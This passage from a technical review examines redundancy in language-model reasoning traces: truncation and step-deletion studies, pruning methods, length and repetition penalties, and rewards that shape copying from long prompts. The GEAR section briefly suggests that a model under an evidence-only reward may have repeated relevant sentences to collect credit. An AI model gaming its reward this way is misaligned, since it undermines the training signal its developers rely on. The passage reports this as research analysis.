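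| Deletion | Remove words or steps from a finished trace and have the model answer from the rest | Whether the answer depends on that copy, provided the answer itself is no longer in the text |
| Retraining | Train a model on shortened traces and test it on new problems | Whether a model can learn to work without the copies, provided it really stops writing them |

### Cutting off the end

The highest estimates of redundancy come from cutting traces short. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,880 correct traces from four reasoning models on GSM8K and MATH-500. They cut each trace after its first step, its second, and so on, and had the model answer after each cut. They counted every step after the earliest cut that gave the right answer as redundant. The redundant share was over 60 per cent for all eight pairs of model and benchmark. On the hardest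 of the five levels in MATH-500, it ranged from 46 to 85 per cent.

In six of the eight pairs, the model gave the right answer after only the first step in at least half of the traces. It had hardly used the trace by then, so the later steps were unnecessary whether or not they repeated anything. Zhai and colleagues did not include a cut before the first step, which would have shown how often the model needed no trace at all. They also counted the earliest right answer even if a later cut gave a wrong one, so lucky guesses raise these figures.

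Their method finds the best place to cut by checking against the correct answer, which a model does not have while working. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) compared rules for stopping without that answer. Zhai and colleagues had found 91 per cent of Qwen3-30B-Thinking's steps on MATH-500 redundant. Stopping this model once consecutive trial answers agreed saved 88 per cent of the tokens, but accuracy fell from 94.4 to 57.0 per cent. Averaged over five benchmarks, accuracy fell from 81.7 to 23.2 per cent.

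Min and colleagues' own rule is more cautious. It looks for a step that closely resembles the one before, then checks that the model's trial answer is confident and stable. Across five models, it cut token use by 26 per cent without lowering average accuracy.

Much of the text that is safe to cut comes after the model has reached its answer. Min and colleagues found that text after this point makes up 41 to 52 per cent of the tokens in traces from five models. In *APR*, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put the share at nearly 45 per cent. On MATH-500, the first complete answer from a 1.5-billion-parameter model matched its final answer 96 per cent of the time.

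The text after a model first reaches its answer consists mostly of re-checking. In one trace from Zhai and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 had enough to answer a question about the domain of log x² after one step, then wrote 85 more steps rederiving the same result and questioning what "log" meant. Removing this re-checking doesn't remove a subtotal that the model copies into its next sum, because that copy comes before the answer. Chang and colleagues similarly distinguish checking the steps of a calculation from checking a finished answer, and they criticize the latter.

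Other traces have no steps that can be cut. When DeepSeek-R1 converted a number to another base, it needed all 45 steps because each one made a new substitution. This is only one trace, but base conversion is the kind of calculation in which a model has to carry a state forward.

Zhai and colleagues also tried ending a trace as soon as two consecutive steps had the same last number. On 450 of DeepSeek-R1's attempts at MATH-500 problems, this removed 68 per cent of the words, but accuracy fell from 72.5 to 32.5 per cent. They explain that the model routinely restates intermediate quantities before the final calculation. A repeated number is therefore a poor sign that the work is over. The rule kept the restated number and removed the calculation that followed, so the result doesn't show that restating numbers helped.

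### Deleting a step from a finished trace

Zhai and colleagues also deleted single steps from complete traces. Only 205 of 11,549 deletions (1.8 per cent) changed the answer. The share was highest for Qwen3 on GSM8K, at 8.9 per cent, while no deletion changed the answer for DeepSeek-R1 on the same benchmark.

This does not establish that almost every step is dispensable, because the end of the trace normally states the answer, and a model can read it off even if a step that produced it is missing. For QwQ-32B, the last 5 per cent of a trace was enough to get the right answer every time. To test whether the calculation depended on a step, the experimenters would have to delete it and have the model regenerate everything after it, as Zhu and colleagues did after changing a carry.

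### How the methods choose what to delete

Two methods from 2025 illustrate the usual ways to prune. TokenSkip scores each token by its importance to the meaning and removes the low-scoring ones. Step-entropy pruning removes whole steps that carry little information, as measured by entropy, which is how uncertain the model was about the next token. Entropy is zero if only one token was possible and high if many were about equally likely.

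These criteria could treat a restated value differently. A copied number is usually easy to predict, so a method that removes low-entropy text would tend to remove copies before the results they came from. It could also remove an easy result the first time it appears, since the number after "18 − 2 =" is easy to predict too. TokenSkip's criterion is a token's apparent importance, and a number can seem important each time it appears, so it could keep the copies.

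In *Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2026) tested TokenSkip on two models from the DeepSeek-R1 family. With TokenSkip, the 7-billion-parameter model used 14 per cent fewer tokens across five mathematics benchmarks, and its average accuracy fell from 59.7 to 56.0 per cent. On MATH-500, it used 31 per cent fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell from 89.2 to 77.6 per cent. The 1.5-billion-parameter model used 9 per cent more tokens, and its average accuracy fell by five points. These figures may understate TokenSkip's performance, because Yuan and colleagues had adapted it to these models and were comparing it with their own method.

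### Numbers matter more than the words around them

Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts*, made a broader comparison. They studied distillation, in which a small "student" model trains on traces from a stronger one, and shortened the traces before training. They scored the text in three ways:

- LLMLingua-2, a trained classifier, estimates how likely a word is to be worth keeping.
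- Entropy measures how uncertain a language model was at each point.
- Surprisal measures how unlikely the model found the text that actually came next.

The main student was Llama 3.1 8B, which trained on 5,000 short traces. With the full traces, it averaged 67.1 per cent on GSM8K and MATH-500. Pruning lowered this as follows:

| What they deleted | 10% deleted | 30% deleted | 50% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
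| Steps, by LLMLingua-2 | 65.2% | 61.7% | 50.1% |
| Steps, by entropy | 63.7% | 58.3% | 46.5% |
| Steps, by surprisal | 64.0% | 58.5% | 45.0% |
| Words, by LLMLingua-2 | 64.6% | 59.4% | 49.0% |
| Words, by entropy | 64.6% | 46.3% | 31.2% |
| Words, by surprisal | 63.2% | 42.2% | 33.3% |
| Words, by surprisal, but no numbers or symbols | 67.5% | 63.2% | 60.8% |

(The paper's full results seem to have the headings for steps and words the wrong way round. The table above follows its text and its separate test of protecting numbers.)

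The choice of score made little difference when pruning whole steps but a large difference when pruning single words. At the 50 per cent setting, entropy and surprisal removed about half of the numbers, operators and logical words such as "therefore". LLMLingua-2 removed 32 per cent of these and 68 per cent of common words such as "the". When Lyu and colleagues stopped the surprisal method from deleting numbers and symbols, accuracy at this setting rose from 33.3 to 60.8 per cent. Some of that gain may come from deleting less text overall, but it is consistent with the multiplication experiment in which Zhu and colleagues could drop the words but kept every number.

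These counts do not separate the first appearance of a number from later ones. An example in the paper suggests that the damage came from losing values altogether. The problem is to find the energy needed to accelerate a 1 kg mass from 2 to 6 metres per second. The full trace calculates energies of 2 and 18 joules, repeats both in "18 − 2 = 16", and repeats 16 as the answer. Entropy pruning removed both copies of the 18 and the subtraction, but kept the final 16. A student is then trained on an answer that does not follow from anything. LLMLingua-2 kept all of these numbers, including the copies.

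Student models also reproduced the gaps left by pruning. One trained on traces pruned by surprisal wrote "2(x1)" instead of "2(x − 1)" on a new problem and answered 7 instead of 4.

The entropy results can't replace a test of step-entropy pruning. The paper says its entropy and surprisal scores favour predictable text, but its formulas give higher scores to unpredictable text. Whether copied numbers are pruned early or late depends on which version is correct.

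### Redundancy spread through the trace

Pruning harmed accuracy less when the traces were long. Lyu and colleagues trained the same student on long traces and tested it on MATH-500 and two sets of competition problems. It scored 27.1 per cent when trained on full traces, and between 23.4 and 28.7 per cent when trained on pruned ones, depending on which of the six methods removed half of the text.

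Lyu and colleagues conclude that the redundancy in long traces is diffuse, meaning that a trace repeats and rephrases its essential reasoning throughout, so when one passage is deleted, another version usually remains. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" appeared in 30 per cent of the steps in the long traces, compared with 0.6 per cent in the short ones. To test whether these self-checking steps were the spare text, they made one method delete more of them and another delete fewer, while keeping the total number of deletions the same. Accuracy in mathematics changed by at most 1.6 points.

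On this view, restatements act as backups, like the second mention of a carry in Dalton's addition experiment. But Lyu and colleagues inferred the repetition from the students' scores rather than counting how often each result appeared. A student that learned little from the full traces would also lose little when they were shortened, and 27.1 per cent is a low score.

The overlap between the methods does not support their further claim that different scores agree on a core of essential steps. They measured overlap by dividing the number of steps that two methods both kept by the number that at least one kept. When LLMLingua-2 and entropy each deleted 30 per cent of the steps, the overlap was 0.53. Two random selections of 70 per cent would share 49 per cent of all steps and together include 91 per cent, which gives 0.54. With half of the steps deleted, the overlap was 0.36, against 0.33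 for random selections. The two methods thus agreed about as often as chance would predict, yet their students scored within four points of each other. This suggests that many steps are interchangeable, although in the short traces deleting half of the steps still lowered scores by 17 to 22 points.

Accuracy after retraining may also understate the loss from pruning if students restore the missing steps in their own answers. Qwen2.5-7B scored 73.3 per cent after training on short traces with half their steps removed, close to its 75.3 per cent with full traces. But its answers were still 87 per cent as long, so it apparently restored much of what was pruned. Students trained on long traces apparently did the same. After LLMLingua-2 removed half of the text, they still wrote 72 to 81 per cent as many tokens on mathematics problems as before. Accuracy after retraining is therefore evidence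 that a model can do without repeated steps only if its own traces no longer contain them.

### When shortening helped

Lyu and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite the short traces to about half their length, with four degrees of freedom. They tested the Llama student on mathematics and on general questions from exams in science and other academic subjects.

| Training traces | Mathematics | General questions |
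|---|---|---|
| Full | 67.1% | 35.4% |
| Surplus words removed, every step kept | 68.1% | 38.2% |
| Steps edited, merged or deleted | 58.8% | 40.6% |
| Key information fused into new statements | 58.0% | 22.9% |
| Whole solution replaced, using a fixed template | 49.4% | 43.4% |

Heavier rewriting lowered the mathematics scores but often raised those on general questions. Lyu and colleagues suggest that rewriting can remove noise on general questions because many lines of argument can support an answer, whereas a mathematical step depends on the exact result of an earlier one. The results on general questions are erratic, however, as the 22.9 per cent figure shows.

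In the mathematics comparison, the gentlest method also removed the least text. Although the instructions were to halve the length, it kept 76 per cent of the text, while the two intermediate methods kept roughly 60 per cent. Part of its advantage may come from keeping more of the trace, including more of its repetition.

### Removing steps that only review

Yuan and colleagues report a more successful method that prunes steps by their role. A language model turns each trace into a graph, with arrows from each step to those that depend on it. The model labels a step "progress" if it produces something new and "review" if it checks, restates or withdraws earlier material. The method deletes a review step if fewer than two later steps depend on it, directly or indirectly, or if it falls in the last tenth of the graph.

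This reduced the average trace from 6,468 to 4,439 tokens and from 16.8 review steps to 4.5. To check what the pruning had cost, Yuan and colleagues gave traces for 1,000 problems to the 7-billion-parameter R1 model and had it answer from them:

| Trace given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full | 98.95% |
| Pruned with the graph | 93.70% |
| Cut to the same length | 73.60% |

Pruning with the graph worked much better than cutting the trace, but cutting is a weak control. It probably removed the end of the trace, which would often remove the answer, while the graph stores the answer separately. Deleting random steps and keeping the answer would have been a fairer comparison. The five-point drop from the full trace also suggests that some deleted review steps were useful, or that the gaps themselves hurt the model's performance.

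After training, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 60.95 per cent on five mathematics benchmarks, up from 59.72, and used 43 per cent fewer tokens. The smaller model gained three points on average but fell from 30.8 to 26.7 per cent on AIME 2024. Training on the pruned traces was only the first of three stages. The second taught the model to prefer shorter correct traces with fewer reviews, and the third trained it on new problems with a penalty for length. These later stages may account for the gain.

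The method's first rule also keeps restatements that later steps use. If a model copies a subtotal and builds a calculation on the copy, many later steps depend on the copy, so the rule keeps it. This works only if the language model draws the arrow from the copy. If it links the calculation to the original result instead, the copy looks unused and the method deletes it. Yuan and colleagues do not report how many deleted steps were restatements and how many were checks.

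In *ChainPrune* (2026), Pan, Yu and colleagues sample several solutions to a problem, merge steps with the same meaning, and train the model to prefer the resulting shorter routes. The trained models used 28 per cent fewer tokens with no overall loss of accuracy. But shorter solutions can still repeat values. In an illustration from the paper, the version of 147 + 264 + 189 + 200 with the fewest tokens still writes the partial sum 411 four times.

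### Penalties for length and repetition

Chang and colleagues trained models with a penalty only for text after the answer first appeared. A wrong answer received no reward, and a correct one received 1, minus a small amount for each token of this later text. At the lower of the two penalty rates, a typical 1,400 tokens of re-checking reduced the reward for a correct answer to 0.72.

After training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's output was 53 per cent shorter, and its average accuracy rose from 44.7 to 52.0 per cent. Part of the gain came from finishing more answers within the 8,192-token limit. The original model failed to finish 73 per cent of its attempts at AIME 2024, where the trained model improved most in relative terms. On MATH-500, where the original model usually finished, accuracy was almost unchanged.

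The reduction is also larger than a drop in re-checking alone can explain. If about 45 per cent of the thinking comes after the answer, removing all of that text would shorten the thinking by only about 45 per cent, and the trained model still kept some of it. It probably also wrote less before the answer, where the penalty did not apply.

Other researchers penalise the length of the whole trace, with mixed results. Chang and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained with ShorterBetter, which uses the length of the shortest correct attempt as its target. On MATH-500, the model produced 68 per cent fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell from 86.7 to 82.6 per cent. DLER, which cuts off attempts at a fixed length during training, raised accuracy on all five benchmarks and roughly halved the output. Its average accuracy was also higher than the more selective penalty's at about the same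 length, so penalising the whole trace does not have to reduce accuracy.

The clearest failures involve harder problems. Pan and colleagues tested a training method that favours short answers, adapted from one used for the Kimi 1.5 model. After this training, a 7-billion-parameter R1 model's score on LiveCodeBench programming problems fell from 31.3 to 17.0 per cent, and its correct solutions were half as long. The 1.5-billion-parameter version's score did not fall.

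Asking a model to be brief can have a similar effect. Min and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B-Thinking three kinds of prompt that limited its words or divided a budget among parts of the problem. It still solved 83 to 92 per cent of MATH-500, down from 94 per cent, but its score on AIME 2025 fell from 83 per cent to between 10 and 37 per cent. None of these tests shows whether the models failed because they stopped restating results or because they left out steps.

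Zhai and colleagues claim to prove that endless reasoning is optimal when the reward ignores length. In their model, a solution needs K successful steps, and each attempt at a step succeeds with probability p. They improve on any finite strategy by letting it continue until it has K successes. But this takes at most K/p more attempts on average, so the improved strategy is both finite and optimal, which means the reward allows padding but does not favour it.

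A repetition penalty conflicts more directly with restating. As the model writes, the penalty lowers the score of every token that has already appeared, often by dividing a positive score by a number such as 1.2. If the correct token in a restated number scores 20 and a wrong token that has not yet appeared scores 18, the penalty reduces the 20 to 16.7, and the wrong token then has the higher score. The risk is especially high for tokens that hold two or three digits, because the right one has appeared before and many wrong ones have not. None of the experiments in this section tests such a penalty, so they don't show how much it might harm a long calculation.

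### Reasoning that a model does not write

Most of the losses above were measured in models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters, released in 2024 or 2025, and may overstate what current models would lose. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in November 2026 that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. A newer model might work out a missing subtotal internally, where an older one needed it written out.

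A model can do only so much of the work internally, because its number of layers is fixed. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) cites work by Brown-Cohen and colleagues that bounds how much step-by-step computation a transformer can do without writing. The paper also finds that correct answers to school mathematics problems often follow invalid traces, especially on harder problems. A right answer after pruning is therefore weak evidence that the remaining text contained everything the model needed, and this evidence gets weaker as models do more of the work internally.

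A model can need its written steps less and still follow them. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models follow their written steps more, regardless of their post-training. If both findings hold for restated values, deleting a correct copy would do less harm in a newer model, but leaving a wrong copy in the trace could do more harm.

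## When models copy the question instead of solving it

Pruning methods rarely distinguish between a result the model worked out and a sentence it copied from its prompt. When the prompt is tens of thousands of tokens long, copied sentences can fill much of the trace. The strongest evidence that this copying does harm is in *Copy Less, Ground More* by Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026). They measured copying in seven models, then trained three models, two of them from the original seven, to copy more selectively.

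### Measuring copied text

Their measure is the *n-gram overlap rate*. To find it, one slides a window of n tokens along the trace, one token at a time, and counts the windows whose exact text also appears somewhere in the prompt. For a trace y of m tokens and a prompt x,

Overlapₙ(y‖x) = (windows of y that appear in x) / (m − n + 1).

Suppose the prompt is "Eggs cost twice as much as tomatoes, while tomatoes cost 1 dollar each", and the model writes "Tomatoes cost 1 dollar each, so eggs cost 2 dollars." If each word is one token and capitals and punctuation don't count, the trace has ten tokens and eight three-token windows. Three of these windows appear in the prompt ("tomatoes cost 1", "cost 1 dollar" and "1 dollar each"), so the 3-gram overlap is 3/8, or 37.5 per cent.

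If the model then repeats "eggs cost 2 dollars", the trace has twelve windows but still three matches, so the overlap rate falls to 25 per cent. Restating a derived result lowers the rate, while each further copy of the sentence about tomatoes would raise it.

The egg example comes from *GSM-∞* by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), which introduced the GSM-Infinite test that Fang and colleagues used. A program links quantities into an arithmetic problem and counts the fewest operations needed to solve it. To lengthen the prompt, it adds quantities that depend on the relevant ones but are not needed for the answer, such as the price of a cake that costs three times as much as an egg. These distractors are so similar to the relevant quantities that a search program could not separate the two by meaning.

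All seven models copied more as the prompts grew from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. The 3-gram overlap rose from 41.5 to 70.8 per cent for Qwen-3.5-Plus and from 20.0 to 29.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, which copied least. Chance matches could explain part of this rise, because a longer prompt contains more three-token phrases for a trace to match. Chance matches of ten tokens are much less likely, and the 10-gram overlap for Qwen3.5-9B still reached 52.7 per cent at 64,000 tokens.

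Claude's figures may be too low, because a summary of its reasoning would probably leave out long copied passages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 says that users see most traces in full, but that a smaller model summarises any reasoning beyond a certain length. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 refers to the same arrangement. These problems tend to produce long traces, so their traces are more likely to be summarised. Anthropic's current developer documentation, *Thinking*, says that the visible text is now always a summary.

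### Heavy copying and wrong answers

Fang and colleagues looked most closely at DeepSeek-V3.2 with prompts of 64,000 tokens. Adding up their results for problems of different lengths gives these totals:

| 10-gram overlap | Answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 208 | 55% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 721 | 64% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 105 | 11% |
| 0.6 or more | 16 | 0% |

The traces averaged about 21,000 tokens while overlap stayed below 0.4, and over 58,000 in the highest group.

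The model was more accurate with moderate copying than with very little, and its accuracy collapsed only when the overlap rose above 0.4. About three-quarters of the wrong answers came from traces with an overlap below 0.4, so heavy copying accounts for a minority of the failures.

This is a correlation, and harder problems might cause both the copying and the errors. To check, Fang and colleagues grouped the answers by the number of operations the problem required. At all seven levels, from 10 operations to 20, accuracy was at most 25 per cent once overlap passed 0.4. So the number of operations can't explain the pattern. But problems with the same number of operations can differ in other ways, such as how easily the model confuses distractors with evidence.

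The grouping also doesn't show whether a model starts copying before or after it gets stuck. A stuck model may copy the prompt because it has no better next step. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) shows how training can produce this behaviour. Suppose a teacher model takes the right next step 90 per cent of the time and repeats a known fact 10 per cent of the time. A student that cannot tell the right step from 19 other plausible ones will spread the 90 per cent over all twenty, giving each 4.5 per cent. Repeating the fact keeps its 10 per cent and becomes the student's most likely choice.

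An example from Pipis and colleagues fits this account. A 1.5-billion-parameter model working on a competition problem kept repeating how to form a two-letter word. When its 32-billion-parameter teacher took over from the same text just before the final loop, it made substantial progress. The problem was still solvable despite the repetition, so the main cause seems to have been the smaller model's difficulty with the next step. Pipis and colleagues also found that the longer a repetition goes on, the more confident a model becomes in continuing it, so copying that begins because the next step is difficult could then make it harder for the model to move on.

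Copying the question also becomes an obstacle when the model runs out of tokens. For two of the smaller Qwen models, most traces with heavy copying stopped at the token limit. Such a trace may fail even if the copied text didn't confuse the model.

### Which parts of the prompt the models copied

Because a program generates the GSM-Infinite problems, Fang and colleagues knew exactly which sentences each answer required. They split each prompt into this key evidence and the distractors, and defined the *grounding ratio* as

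r = Overlap₁₀(y‖key evidence) / Overlap₁₀(y‖distractors).

If 12 per cent of a trace's windows match the key evidence and 24 per cent match the distractors, the ratio r is 0.5. If the evidence made up only a twentieth of the prompt, copying at random would give a ratio of about 0.05, so an r of 0.5 would be quite selective.

DeepSeek-V3.2's correct answers had higher grounding ratios than its wrong ones. Their traces copied more of the evidence and less of everything else. The same was true of five of the six other models. The exception was Claude Opus 4.5, which copied so little that the ratio was not very informative.

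This result rules out the idea that copying from the prompt is always bad. But it is still a correlation, since a model that understands a problem will naturally write down the facts that matter. Experiments that supply the copies are better evidence of cause. *ReContext* (Zhao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used a model's own attention to pick out relevant sentences from prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, then placed copies of them just before the question. Average accuracy over three models and eight tasks rose from 24 to 30 per cent, and all three models improved. The full prompt was still available, so the copies added no new information. They may have helped by shortening the lookup or by marking which sentences mattered.

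Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, got a larger gain by also removing the original text. They placed GSM8K problems among about 26,000 tokens of unrelated essays. Mistral 7B solved 35.5 per cent of the problems directly, but 66.7 per cent when it first recited the relevant text and then worked only from that copy.

Much of this gain probably came from dropping the essays. In another test, Du and colleagues put 30,000 blank tokens before the evidence and the question directly after it. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and 17 per cent for Mistral. Both are older, small models, and three commercial models generally lost less accuracy when blank tokens separated the evidence from the question. Moving a fact close to where it is used does not undo all the effects of a long context.

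### Rewarding some copies and penalising others

Fang and colleagues then tested whether training a model to copy selectively would make it more accurate. Their reward, GEAR (Grounding Evidence-Aware Reward), is

R = R_acc + α · Overlapₙ(y‖key evidence) − β · Overlapₙ(y‖distractors).

R_acc is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term rewards copying the evidence, and the third penalises copying the distractors. Any n-gram that appears in both parts of the prompt is exempt from the penalty. The main experiments used 3-grams, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.3.

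With these weights, a correct answer always scores at least 0.7 and a wrong one at most 0.1, so a model cannot raise its score by giving up accuracy to copy well. The training method compares eight attempts at each problem, and the copying terms matter most when accuracy does not separate them. If all eight are right, the copying terms alone determine which ones the model should imitate.

The team trained three Qwen3.5 models with 9, 27 and 35 billion parameters on 3,200 problems. A thousand came from GSM-Infinite and a thousand from PhantomWiki, which generates fictional encyclopedias. For the other 1,200, a language model wrote questions about one to three short passages from a longer web document, so the key evidence was known from the start. Training prompts had 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. The tests were five other benchmarks, with these average scores:

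| Model | Longest prompt | Before training | Accuracy reward only | With evidence reward | With both terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B | 32,000 | 68.7 | 78.5 | 73.4 | 81.3 |
| 9B | 128,000 | 59.2 | 70.2 | 61.9 | 74.8 |
| 27B | 32,000 | 75.2 | 80.6 | 78.2 | 82.1 |
| 27B | 128,000 | 71.5 | 75.3 | 72.9 | 77.4 |
| 35B | 32,000 | 73.7 | 80.2 | 78.5 | 82.3 |
| 35B | 128,000 | 65.6 | 73.4 | 71.2 | 76.2 |

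GEAR beat the accuracy reward in every comparison, by up to 4.6 points. GEAR's advantage was larger with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, four times as long as the longest prompts in training. However, most of the total improvement came from ordinary training on accuracy.

Rewarding copies of the evidence without penalising other copies lowered the models' scores by up to 8.3 points. On the Ruler benchmark, the 35-billion-parameter model's reasoning doubled from 2,808 to 5,727 tokens while its overlap rate hardly changed (35.7 against 36.6 per cent), so it was copying about twice as much text. Adding a penalty for other copies reduced overlap to 27.0 per cent and the reasoning to 2,066 tokens.

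According to Fang and colleagues, the evidence reward alone encourages a model to copy from everywhere. But the model may instead have learned to repeat evidence it had already copied. The reward formula measures overlap as a share of the trace, so copying distractors lowers the reward, whereas copying the same relevant sentence ten times earns credit each time. The published overlap figures for this model do not separate evidence from distractors, so they do not show which explanation is right.

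Penalising distractors without rewarding evidence also failed. The 9-billion-parameter model scored 72.0 on the shorter prompts, compared with 78.5 with the accuracy reward alone. Fang and colleagues suggest that it learned to avoid all copying, even of facts it needed. When the evidence reward and the distractor penalty had equal weights, the advantage over the accuracy reward disappeared, with an average of 78.4 when both weights were 0.1 and 78.6 when both were 0.3.

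One example shows why overlap and repetition need separate measures. Models had to find the three most frequent words in a long list of made-up words. The untrained model copied the list until it ran out of tokens, with an overlap of 97.6 per cent. After training on accuracy alone, the model repeated one candidate word until it reached the same limit, with an overlap of zero. The model trained with GEAR named the right three words in 2,920 tokens without writing out the list. Small transformers had also found the most frequent symbol more reliably without a scratchpad.

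### Given facts and derived results

The facts in a prompt are available to the model before it writes anything, so even its first copy of a fact in the trace repeats existing text. The first written copy of a derived result can be indispensable, because the result is not in the text until the model works it out and writes it down. Evidence that models copy too much of the prompt therefore doesn't show that they restate too many subtotals.

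Copying a given fact can still help a model in some of the same ways as restating a result. In the counting experiment by Shan and colleagues, the models no longer needed the original records once they had copied them into the trace. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, found that answers with more text copied from the supplied documents tended to contain fewer claims that contradicted or went beyond those documents.

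A blanket penalty on repetition or length discourages both useful and useless copying, so it shows only the net effect and could not have revealed this difference. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), a penalty on long reasoning lowered accuracy from 24.6 to 20.9 per cent, but the drop does not show whether the model lost copied facts, calculations or checks. GEAR's two terms separate evidence from distractors, and tests with one term removed show that a model benefits from learning to treat them differently.

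In *REFACT*, Jin, Xiao and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with a different reward. They trained Qwen3-8B to quote only the facts that each step of its reasoning needed. On average, restated facts per trace fell from 22 to 7 and reasoning length fell from 1,177 to 677 tokens. The average score on questions about long documents rose from 56.0 to 58.4. Rewarding the model for quoting only from the relevant passages lowered the score by a point. The score rose only when the reward also required that a second model could answer the question from the quoted facts alone.

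GEAR slightly affects restated results through their names. If a model writes "the number of lions in the zoo is 12", the 12 may be its own result, but the words before it probably come from the prompt. The reward then encourages the model to repeat the names of relevant quantities and discourages it from repeating irrelevant ones, whatever numbers follow. As with index hints, some of the benefit could come from the label.

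A reward for the numbers themselves would test restating more directly. GSM-Infinite would suit this, because the program that generates each problem also has every intermediate value. Researchers could reward a model for repeating a subtotal just before a step that uses it, and penalise repeats that no later step needs. *Highlight-Then-Summarize* (2026) describes a related approach for long documents, with separate rewards for selecting evidence and summarising it. Such a reward would be harder to design for competition mathematics, because the useful intermediate results depend on which solution the model finds.
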